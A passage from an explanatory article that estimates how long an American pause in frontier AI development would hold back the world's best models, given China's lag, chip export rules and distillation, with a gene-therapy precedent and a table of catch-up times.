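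Some other countries did not follow the FDA. British regulators let a similar trial for children with immune disease continue in 2003. That October, China approved the world's first commercial gene therapy, a cancer treatment delivered by the same broad type of virus that had killed Gelsinger. The early approval didn't give China a lasting lead, since American and European researchers later developed many of the field's most important treatments.

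### If only American developers stopped

Chinese AI developers are much closer to the frontier. Amodei's estimate that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead gives a rough idea of how long a halt in the United States could hold back the world's best models. If Chinese developers are *g* months behind and continue at a fraction *f* of their previous speed, they reach the level at which the Americans stopped after

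*g* / *f* months.

| Chinese lag when the halt begins | At full speed | At three-quarters speed | At half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |

Chinese developers could slow to half their current pace if they lose access to American technology. Many have trained models on Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

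Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers this the main reason China is closing the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. An American halt wouldn't end distillation immediately, because Chinese developers could still learn from existing models. The halt would matter more once they had caught up and had no stronger model to learn from.

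The lag could also be longer than it looks, because researchers usually compare public models, while OpenAI and Anthropic have much stronger unreleased ones. But an American halt would leave Nvidia with fewer customers at home and more reason to lobby for sales to China. Easier access to chips could help Chinese labs catch up considerably faster.

In the earlier example of a 52-week American stop, Chinese developers were nine months behind and carried on at full speed, so the frontier lost only 39 weeks. If they slowed to half speed, they would need 18 months to catch up, and the frontier would lose the whole year. A short American halt would therefore probably delay the world's best models by nearly its full length, while a halt of several years would mostly hand the lead to China unless China stopped too. Amodei notes that the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents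 to each other, but the hotline doesn't commit either of them to stopping.
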